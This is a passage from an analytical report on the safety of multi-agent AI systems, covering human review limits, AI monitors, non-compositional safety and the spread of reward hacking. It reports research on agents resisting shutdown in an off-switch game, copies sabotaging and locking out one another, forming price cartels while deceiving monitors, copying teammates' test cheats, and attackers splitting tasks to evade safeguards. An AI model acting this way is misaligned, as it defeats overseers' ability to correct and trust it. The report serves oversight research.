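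A time limit on each subagent is simpler and needs no signal from the orchestrator. *EffGen* gives subagents half the parent's time by default. A short limit will also end some slow but legitimate jobs, while a long one gives a stray agent more time to act. None of these controls can recover money that the payment agent has already sent.

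## How decisions accumulate without human review

A person can stop a system or reverse one of its actions only after noticing that something is wrong. By then, agents may have made hundreds of choices that depend on that action. Undoing it means undoing those choices as well, even if each was reasonable.

### Reasonable steps that are hard to undo

Suppose the laboratory asks its agents to set up a new kind of test. Two suppliers sell suitable kits, and no person reviews the agents' choices along the way.

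| Step | What an agent does | Why it is reasonable | Cost of switching to supplier B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys a trial kit from supplier A | It is 5% cheaper | 50 pounds |
| 2 | Writes the test procedure for A's kit | The laboratory already has that kit | 400 pounds |
| 3 | Buys a reader that accepts only A's kits | The procedure requires one | 3,000 pounds |
| 4 | Signs a two-year contract with A | It brings a discount on kits the laboratory now needs | 12,000 pounds |

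Supplier B's kits keep for longer once opened, which would have saved the laboratory 2,000 pounds over the two years. No agent knew this at step 1. If an agent finds out after step 2, switching costs 400 pounds and is worthwhile. After step 3, switching costs more than it saves, so even a fully informed agent should stay with supplier A. A human review could have improved the outcome only before the laboratory bought the reader.

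In this example, the laboratory ends up with the worse supplier even though no agent stated anything false or broke a rule. A checker that examined the four steps one at a time would approve them all, and each step counts as a success under the product rule. An error cascade, by contrast, starts with a mistake that a checker with the right evidence can find.

Economists call this path dependence. W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that when each use of a technology makes it more attractive to the next user, small early events can determine which technology becomes dominant, even if another would have been better. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that lasting commitment to a clearly worse option should be rare, because somebody can usually profit by switching. But people can switch only if they know about the better option. The laboratory's manager may see only the test results and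 a supply contract, and supplier B appears in neither.

The agents' logs may record the choice, but someone would have to look for it. The choice probably won't appear in the orchestrator's summary, since He estimates that only about 7 of 100 findings get through two levels of agents. Running the system again may not explain the choice either, because the agents may choose differently. Eight of the 35 developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed mentioned that it is hard to reproduce what an agent did.

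### The arithmetic of review

Fifty agents that each take 40 consequential actions an hour take 2,000 in total. A person who needs a minute to check each action can check 60 an hour, or 3%, so checking everything would require 34 reviewers. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the agents take two harmful actions an hour. A single reviewer comes across one about every 17 hours, during which the agents take about 33.

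The harm also depends on how long it takes someone to notice a problem.

| Time until someone notices | Actions by then | Harmful actions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 167 | 0.2 |
| 1 hour | 2,000 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 16,000 | 16 |
| A weekend (64 hours) | 128,000 | 128 |

These figures rest on the assumption that harmful actions are unrelated. A single early choice can do more damage if later work builds on it. If five new actions an hour depend on the choice, there are 40 to redo after eight hours, and noticing the problem in half the time halves the rework. If further work builds on those actions, so that the total doubles every two hours, it grows 16-fold in eight hours and 256-fold in sixteen. Noticing the problem after eight hours instead of sixteen then avoids 94% of the rework.

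### How much agents now do on their own

The time horizon of up to 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026 refers to a skilled person's working time, so an agent may finish much sooner. The exact figure is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the speed of improvement changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would be 2.3 times longer or shorter.

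Agents do worse on companies' everyday work than on METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at an 80% success rate. Estimates derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents with this failure rate need more supervision than the 27-hour figure suggests.

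Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, including those with Claude Code. Half of Claude Code's turns, measured from when it starts working to when it stops, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Because agents can work in parallel, a reviewer's workload depends more on the total amount of work they do than on the longest run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation, including subagents, did 24.8 hours of work for each eight-hour human workday. An hour of daily review would allow less than two and a half minutes for each agent-hour. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of its daily users regularly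 ran more than 60 agent-hours a day. At that volume, an hour of review would allow less than a minute for each. OpenAI builds these agents, so its staff probably use them far more than people at most companies.

People also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, new Claude Code users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That explanation is plausible for one agent, but someone running several can interrupt only the one they are watching.

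Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Why people approve harmful actions

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out problems, people using it missed more of them than people without it, and some followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Approval fatigue is a separate problem in which people pay less attention after many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

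Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of human review of an AI agent's actions. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

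Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, because most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had answered 50 requests may have included more people who click quickly.

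Human reviewers may also miss agents' harmful actions because such actions are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in images that resembled baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer may miss an even larger share of harmful actions when only one action in 1,000 is harmful.

If the single reviewer of fifty agents caught 13.6% of the harmful actions they checked, as the testers did, they would stop one about every 120 hours, or 15 working days. Even 34 reviewers checking every action would miss 1.7 of the two harmful ones each hour. Reviewers might catch more in practice, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also testing a product that replaces these approvals.

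In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

A company can measure its reviewers in the same way, by inserting harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many they refuse. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans. Such a test would give developers like those Lee and colleagues interviewed a way to tell whether this safeguard works.

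### Four ways to arrange review

| Arrangement | What the person reviews | What it misses in a composite system |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every act | Each action before it happens | Harm that appears only when actions are combined |
| Approval of the plan | The intended steps before work starts | Choices that subagents make later |
| Review of exceptions | Actions that meet a fixed rule, such as payments above a certain sum | Harm from several actions that each stay within the rule |
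| AI monitor that alerts a person | Actions that a model flags as suspicious | Harm that the monitor misjudges or lacks the information to see |

*Approval of every act* lets a person stop any single action, but few people can review actions well for long. In the laboratory purchase, a person who approved the three orders one at a time could have made the same mistake as the payment agent. Khan's tests also showed that when agents work in parallel, withholding approval for one action may not stop the rest of the plan.

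*Approval of the plan* focuses the person's attention on the stage when changes are still easy to make. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently examine plans more closely, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Nobody has measured how many harmful plans they catch.

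A plan can also leave out the choice that matters. The laboratory's manager would have learned nothing about the reader or the two-year contract from a plan that read "Set up the new test with a suitable kit." Agents would need to get approval before making any commitment that is hard to reverse and not in the plan. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. In a composite system, a subagent's question may also go to the orchestrator, which can answer it without telling anyone.

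*Review of exceptions* reduces the number of actions a person has to check. Suppose a rule selects 60 actions an hour, as many as one person can check, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. The reviewer then sees 1.6 harmful actions an hour instead of 0.06. Harmful actions make up 2.7% of the actions reviewed instead of 0.1%, which should make it easier to stay alert.

An obvious rule is to require human review of irreversible actions. By Claude's estimates in Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of customers' tool calls were irreversible, which would be 16 of the fifty agents' 2,000 actions an hour. However, the study examined each call separately and could not track how calls combined. In the kit example, the agents could have cancelled each early purchase for a modest sum, but together the purchases made it too expensive to change supplier. Rules based on totals would catch more of this harm,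 as a running total would have done in the laboratory purchase.

*AI monitors* have the best measured results. In the experiment with paid testers, Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and missed only six that they blocked. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the monitor caught, but only 5% of those it missed. A person who repeats the monitor's work therefore adds little, but someone with different information, such as the laboratory's budget, could add more.

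Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The monitor is weaker against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British firm that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. The monitor missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

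False alarms can overload the person who receives the alerts. If a monitor catches 89% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it sends about 22 alerts an hour for the fifty agents, and fewer than two of those are real. If it wrongly flags 5%, it sends about 102, which is more than one person can check. Anthropic does not report how often its check blocks harmless commands. The check avoids most alerts by blocking the action and letting Claude look for a safer way. Manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

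A monitor in a composite system needs the records of all the agents, and if it runs on the same model as the agents, it may make the same mistakes.

### When less review is justified

Reviewing an action is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If h is the chance that an action is harmful, q the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss avoided by catching it now and c the cost of the review, the condition is

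h × q × L > c

Suppose reviewing an action takes a minute and costs 50 pence, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, reviewing every action pays only when catching a harmful one saves more than about 3,700 pounds. If they caught all of them, the threshold would be 500 pounds. Deleting a customer database could easily cost more than either sum, while overwriting a temporary file costs almost nothing because the agent can create it again.

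L is often small in software development because programmers can restore earlier versions of their code and automatic tests check new code in minutes. A person can then review the finished change before it reaches customers. At Adobe, agents build and check web pages without approval for each step, and engineers receive the result for review. Anthropic reports that business users of the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be because its most active customers adopted the check first.

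Tests also let a company use agents that often fail, provided the failures are easy to detect. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Work that depends on judgement has no such test, and an expert still had to read Claude Opus 5.5's designs for new AI tests to assess them. Newsroom America reports that the designs were rated "borderline above the bar" in METR's update, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

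Some actions in software also cannot be undone, such as publishing a password or private code. Anthropic's automatic check is designed never to approve sending such data outside the company, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A program can also pass every ordinary test despite a poor early design, such as storing its data in a way that will be hard to change once other programs depend on it. It is best to review that choice before the next agent starts building on it.

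## Why individually safe agents can form an unsafe system

People can review only a small share of what agents do, so safety depends heavily on the tests each agent passes before it starts work. Those tests protect a system of several agents only if agents that are safe alone remain safe together, and simple counterexamples show that they may not.

### What it means for safety to compose

A property is compositional if a system has it whenever every part does. Being written in English is compositional, because a book is in English if every page is. Being light enough to carry is not, because ten boxes that a person can carry one at a time may be too heavy to carry together. One counterexample proves that a property is not compositional, but it doesn't show how often a system lacks the property when all its parts have it.

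Individually safe agents can form an unsafe system when their abilities combine. Suppose one agent can read a company's customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can email anyone but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can do so together if the first can pass text to the second.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts this in mathematical form. The method starts from a set of abilities, a list of forbidden results, and rules stating which abilities together produce a further one. The closure of a set, cl, is everything a system can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. For reading, sending and leaking:

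cl({read}) = {read}, cl({send}) = {send}, cl({read, send}) = {read, send, leak}

Two individually safe agents can form an unsafe system only if at least one rule has two or more conditions. If every rule had only one, one of the agents could already reach alone anything the two could reach together. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that if a combination of skills (add-on packages that give an agent new abilities) is safe, each skill in it is also safe alone, because combining skills only adds ways to use them.

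Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper's practical contribution is a test for whether a group of agents is unsafe. A group is unsafe exactly when its combined abilities include a "minimal unsafe set", a set of abilities that is dangerous but becomes safe if any one is removed. A company could list these sets once and check each new group against the list.

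Checking whether a given set belongs on the list takes one fast closure calculation for the whole set and one more for each ability left out. Spera's claim that this check is coNP-complete, which would make it impractical for large systems, therefore appears to be wrong. The main difficulty is that the list can grow exponentially. Someone must also write down all the rules, which is hardly possible for general-purpose agents. Spera has a provisional patent on the method.

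Facts that are harmless separately can also become sensitive when combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which one agent has John's customer number, another has the purchases made under each number, and a third has the insurance claims. Anyone who questions all three can learn that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can then infer that he is worried about an undiagnosed one.

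A chain of agents can leak private data even if no agent discloses any of it directly. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines this leak as the amount that the final output reveals about all the agents' private data. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) found that controls on single steps address this kind of leak least.

In the third case, as in the laboratory purchase, each agent stays within a limit but their combined actions exceed it. Suppose two agents manage prescriptions for the same adult, and each prescribes 3 grams of paracetamol a day. Each prescription is below the usual daily maximum of 4 grams, but the patient receives 6.

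People can exploit these gaps. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that attackers have divided harmful work into harmless-looking parts to get past agents' safeguards.

### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the "off-switch game". An agent can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. The action is worth u to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u, while the agent has only an estimate. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is at least as good as acting, because the human will stop the action whenever u is negative.

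Waiting becomes less attractive if the human makes mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, use β for how error-prone the human is. If the agent's estimate of u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent prefers to wait when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to act or switch itself off without asking.

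Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents that each control one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 × u₁ + 0.6 × u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Each would wait for approval if the other were off, because 0.48 is below 0.5. The table shows what each agent expects to gain.

| What the other agent does | Agent 1 launches | Agent 1 waits | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
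|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off | 0.48 | **0.49** | 0.48 | **0.49** |
| Waits | **0.41** | 0.39 | 0.39 | **0.40** |
| Launches | **−0.10** | −0.18 | **0.10** | 0.03 |

If both agents start by waiting, agent 1 does better to launch, and agent 2 then does better to launch too. Both launching is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone. It is the game's only equilibrium in which the agents make definite choices rather than randomizing. Both agents expect a lower payoff from it than if they had both waited. They launch because if one waits, the human can run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

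The proof looks at what an agent adds. Suppose agent 2 launches. Agent 1 then receives u₂ plus an amount that depends on its own action. Switching off adds 0, and launching adds z, the value of both campaigns together minus u₂. Waiting lets the human choose between these two outcomes. This is the original single-agent game with z in place of u₁, so agent 1 waits only if its estimate of z passes the same test.

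If the two campaigns' values add up, z equals u₁ and the test gives the same answer as before, so any number of corrigible agents form a corrigible group. In the example, however, z is 0.4 × u₁ − 0.4 × u₂. Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384 and would wait only if it were at most 0.16, so it does not wait. The agents do not have to be close to the limit of 0.5 for this to happen. By the same formula, both launching is stable whenever each agent expects its own campaign to be worth more than 0.3 and the other's to do as much harm as its own does good.

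An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates the role of expectations with two countries' cyber-defence systems. Both systems would gain most by waiting for their governments, but each acts at once if it expects the other to do so.

The proof covers two agents and one human. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs, and can override the off switch. If the human never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse, since it only gives the human more options. The result shows that testing agents one at a time cannot guarantee that a group will accept correction. It does not predict how often real groups will resist correction, because language models do not calculate payoffs as the agents in the proof do. A company can avoid this particular failure by using software that blocks any launch without approval.

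### Organisations that act less ethically than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with teams of agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to produce a business plan in a scenario based on a case in which US authorities had taken action against a company. In two others, a software team had to write a program, either to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each task, harmful choices could bring better business results. For example, false news stories attracted more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

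In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and noted that its most profitable customers often came from poorer households and certain minorities. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans. A team of agents proposed using postcodes associated with low incomes to find profitable customers, and added a compliance plan to protect the bank from scrutiny.

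A grading model scored the ethics of the consultancy plans from 1 to 7, using principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the plans also judged the teams' plans less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' plans.

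The agents' messages suggest why. Agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, did not consider ethics, whereas agents working alone, which had the whole request, always did. Some team members objected by email, but the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them, so the final plan came from the agents willing to continue. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation even though its own program was more balanced.

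Results for a newer model were mixed. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on an ethics scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

Shen and colleagues found large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 but usually none with two GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Varying the size, roles and links of 90 consultancies made little difference. All these models are at least about a year old, so the size of the gap in the newest models is unknown.

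### Conflict and collusion between copies of one model

Shen and colleagues' agents shared a goal. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which it gave three copies of the same model incompatible instructions. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They locked one another's accounts, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own code.

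Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, but Mythos agents often locked the others out before settling. A more capable model can therefore do damage sooner, even if it is better at ending the conflict.

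A truce also didn't guarantee that users got what they had asked for. In many of the successful runs, the agents cleaned up their harmful code and asked a person to intervene. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its language.

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a pricing game where each had to maximise its own profit from a product that cost them all the same. In the standard version, Bertrand competition, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they used the public price list to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic did not report how far prices rose above cost or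 how many games it ran.

Newer models do not necessarily collude less. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. In one case, Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so a monitor that read only the agents' messages would have missed the plan.

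### Are these just single-agent faults?

A sceptic could argue that these are ordinary faults of single agents, which occur more often when there are more agents. If 50 agents work on each job and each independently misbehaves in 1% of jobs, at least one will misbehave in about 40% of jobs (1 − 0.99^50). If so, better tests of single agents would be enough.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines emergent systemic risk as a problem that does not show up in tests of single models, arises from interaction between models, and makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. The paper proposes this definition but does not test it in experiments.

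To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to run the same job in three ways:

- one agent does all the work;
- several agents work without contact, and ordinary software pools their results;
- the same number of agents work together.

A comparison of separate and connected agents should use the same model, tools, information and total budget for both. If the separate agents cause as much harm as the connected ones, the number of attempts explains it. If the harm appears or grows only when the agents are connected, the connections contribute to it.

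The sceptic's explanation fails for the customer records, John's purchases and the paracetamol, because no agent in those examples has a fault to repeat. It also fits poorly with Xu and colleagues' office tasks. Having several agents was not enough to cause the problem there, since groups of peers took unapproved actions about as rarely as a single agent. Systems with three levels of supervisors took them far more often.

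A group effect can also shrink under a closer comparison with separate agents. In another experiment, Anthropic had 45 connected agents search for software vulnerabilities. They found 266, compared with 21 for separate agents. But the connected agents used about four times as much text and searched code that the separate agents had not been assigned. In the code that both groups searched, they found about the same number of vulnerabilities relative to the amount of text they used.

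Shen and colleagues compared teams with single agents, but not with a pool of separate agents. A team has several chances to produce a harmful plan, and its members stop writing to members that refuse. A fairer comparison would collect one plan from each of several separate agents, discard the refusals and keep the most profitable plan. On the lending task, the most profitable and least ethical plans came from teams even though single agents had 15 attempts, which suggests that extra attempts do not explain the whole gap between teams and single agents. But switching to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on two of the three kinds of task, so the model's behaviour also matters.

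The translation conflict had no single-agent comparison. Each saboteur acted harmfully itself, so testing one agent alone might have revealed the fault. Researchers could check this by replacing two of the agents with simple programs that keep undoing the third agent's work. If the third agent still responds with sabotage, the conflict does not depend on other agents' reactions.

One agent cannot form a cartel, but it could be tested alone in a pricing game against programs that always undercut it, always match it or ignore it. If it keeps prices high only against programs that match it, the harm depends on how its competitors respond. Anderson writes that Anthropic traced cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation of competing businesses, to training for business and for resisting hostile agents. Anderson adds that the cartels disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8,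 but NeuronFeed reports that the model formed some in business simulations. If Anthropic's explanation is right, training gives each agent a tendency to collude, but the tendency does harm only when there are other agents to collude with.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses statistics to look for information about a group's future found in its members' combined behaviour but not in any one member's. This method can help distinguish a coordinated group from a mere collection of agents, but it cannot show whether the coordination is harmful.

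### When separate duties make a system safer

Dividing work can also make a system safer than its parts. Companies have long required one employee to prepare a payment and another to approve it, so that neither can steal money alone. The same rule can protect against a faulty agent. If each of two agents would wrongly accept 5% of bad payments, and their errors are independent, both would accept the same bad payment 0.25% of the time. If their errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's nine models were on average, that rises to about 2.1%, which is still less than half of what one agent would let through.

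Here, the system can be safe even if one part is unsafe. The theorem in *Runaway Reaction* assumes that combining parts only adds possibilities. It does not apply because an agent that approves payments can also block them.

Patil and colleagues tested whether agents can protect private information by checking one another's decisions. An attacking agent questioned several others, each of which held part of the data. When Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro agents decided alone whether to answer, they blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive requests. In another version, the agents shared a record of earlier questions and voted on each request, and a single vote against answering blocked it. These groups blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive requests, while 66% to 70% of harmless requests still succeeded.

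Separate agents could block as many sensitive requests as the group if they considered how the questioner might use each answer. They then blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive requests, but only 53% to 62% of harmless ones succeeded. The group's main advantage was therefore that it blocked fewer harmless requests. Both the voting and the shared record probably helped, since the record showed how the questions fitted together. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for finding the secret, so real attackers might succeed less often.

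In these groups, one objection was enough to stop an answer, whereas the agents in Shen and colleagues' teams could leave an objecting agent out. An agent with ethical concerns, like any other checker, needs the power to stop the work.

### Testing the whole system

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds of tests of groups of agents in these cards: Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists "multi-agent orchestration" as a capability, alongside others such as mathematics and web search.

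Developers already compare the performance of one agent with that of several. According to jc-aiwiki, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that one agent scored 88.0 and several scored 93.3 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Making the same comparison on safety tests would show whether better performance comes with reduced safety, as it did for Shen and colleagues' teams.

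A test of the whole system would need to include the agents' real tools, permissions, shared files and links, and measure their combined effect.

| Property | Question for one agent | Question for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Can this agent cause the forbidden result? | Can agents that exchange information cause it together? |
| Privacy | Does this answer reveal a secret? | What could someone infer from all the answers? |
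| Limits | Is this agent's total within its limit? | Is the total for all agents within the shared limit? |
| Correction | Does this agent stop when told to? | Does all the work stop, even if other agents continue at first? |

The test should also include situations that a single agent never faces, such as incompatible instructions between agents, competition for something scarce, and objections from another agent. It would need many runs, because groups can behave differently each time. If a group completes 12 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. It would take about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%.

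No company can test every possible group of agents. If ten agents can combine freely, they can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and any change to a model or a permission adds more cases to test. A company could test and approve particular teams and use software to stop other agents from joining them. But it would have to repeat the tests after each important change, and its agents could no longer choose new partners as they work.

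## How cheating and new goals spread between agents

Tests before deployment also can't cover what agents pick up from one another afterward. An agent that follows a rule on its own may break it after reading that another agent broke it and succeeded. In 2026, researchers measured how often this happens. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to.

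### From one shortcut to a common practice

Suppose the laboratory requires a manager's approval for any order above 5,000 pounds. Cheating could spread among its buying agents in four steps:

1. One agent can't get approval in time, so it splits an 8,000-pound order into two orders of 4,000.
2. The payment agent pays both, and the shared order log lists them as accepted.
3. Other buying agents read the log. Some learn a method they had not thought of, and some conclude that the laboratory tolerates split orders.
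4. A few agents neglect their own projects and help the others split orders.

An error cascade spreads because agents don't notice a mistake. Here the agents know the rule, and the log they read is accurate, so a filter that compares messages with known facts would block none of them.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Most studies of reward hacking have tested one model at a time.

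### Cheating after a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's cheating. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and analysis of each in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

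Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents and gave each team a record of the code its members had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because teams where nobody had cheated may have had problems that made cheating harder or less tempting. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw. The effect was still large in all three OpenAI models.

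| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first column shows that some agents cheat without an example. Vaid traced much of this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents worked alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence. The first cheats therefore came more from how the instructions described success than from being in a team.

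A teammate's cheat could spread because it shows other agents a method that works or because its acceptance looks like permission. Vaid's controls suggest that both matter. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating even though it described no method. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled "rejected", so they had seen a method but no sign that it was allowed.

Rejecting bad work is not enough if other agents can still read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the code next cheated. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

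Some models resist cheating much better than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for all of Anthropic's models or for other tests. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### How far the habit travels

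Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem, even though the new record was empty. Within one conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore prevent most of the repeated cheating, but the new agent also loses any useful context missing from the notes.

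Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating spreads through a large organisation. Each network included one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. The agents saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Those with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

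Copying can't explain all of this. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the other agents, so many of the first cheaters had probably not seen another agent cheat. They may have reacted to honest neighbours' failures. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

The task also made a large difference. The paper's counts imply that four of the 12 networks worked on a second problem, and only the planted agents cheated on it.

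### What slows the spread

The table shows how several interventions affected GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in about 80% of Vaid's runs.

| Intervention | Label on the cheat | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest agent leaves a note above its own code | Accepted | 96% | 93% |
| A note admits that the test is faulty | Accepted | 95% | 81% |
| A line says that an audit reversed the acceptance | Accepted | 96% | 68% |
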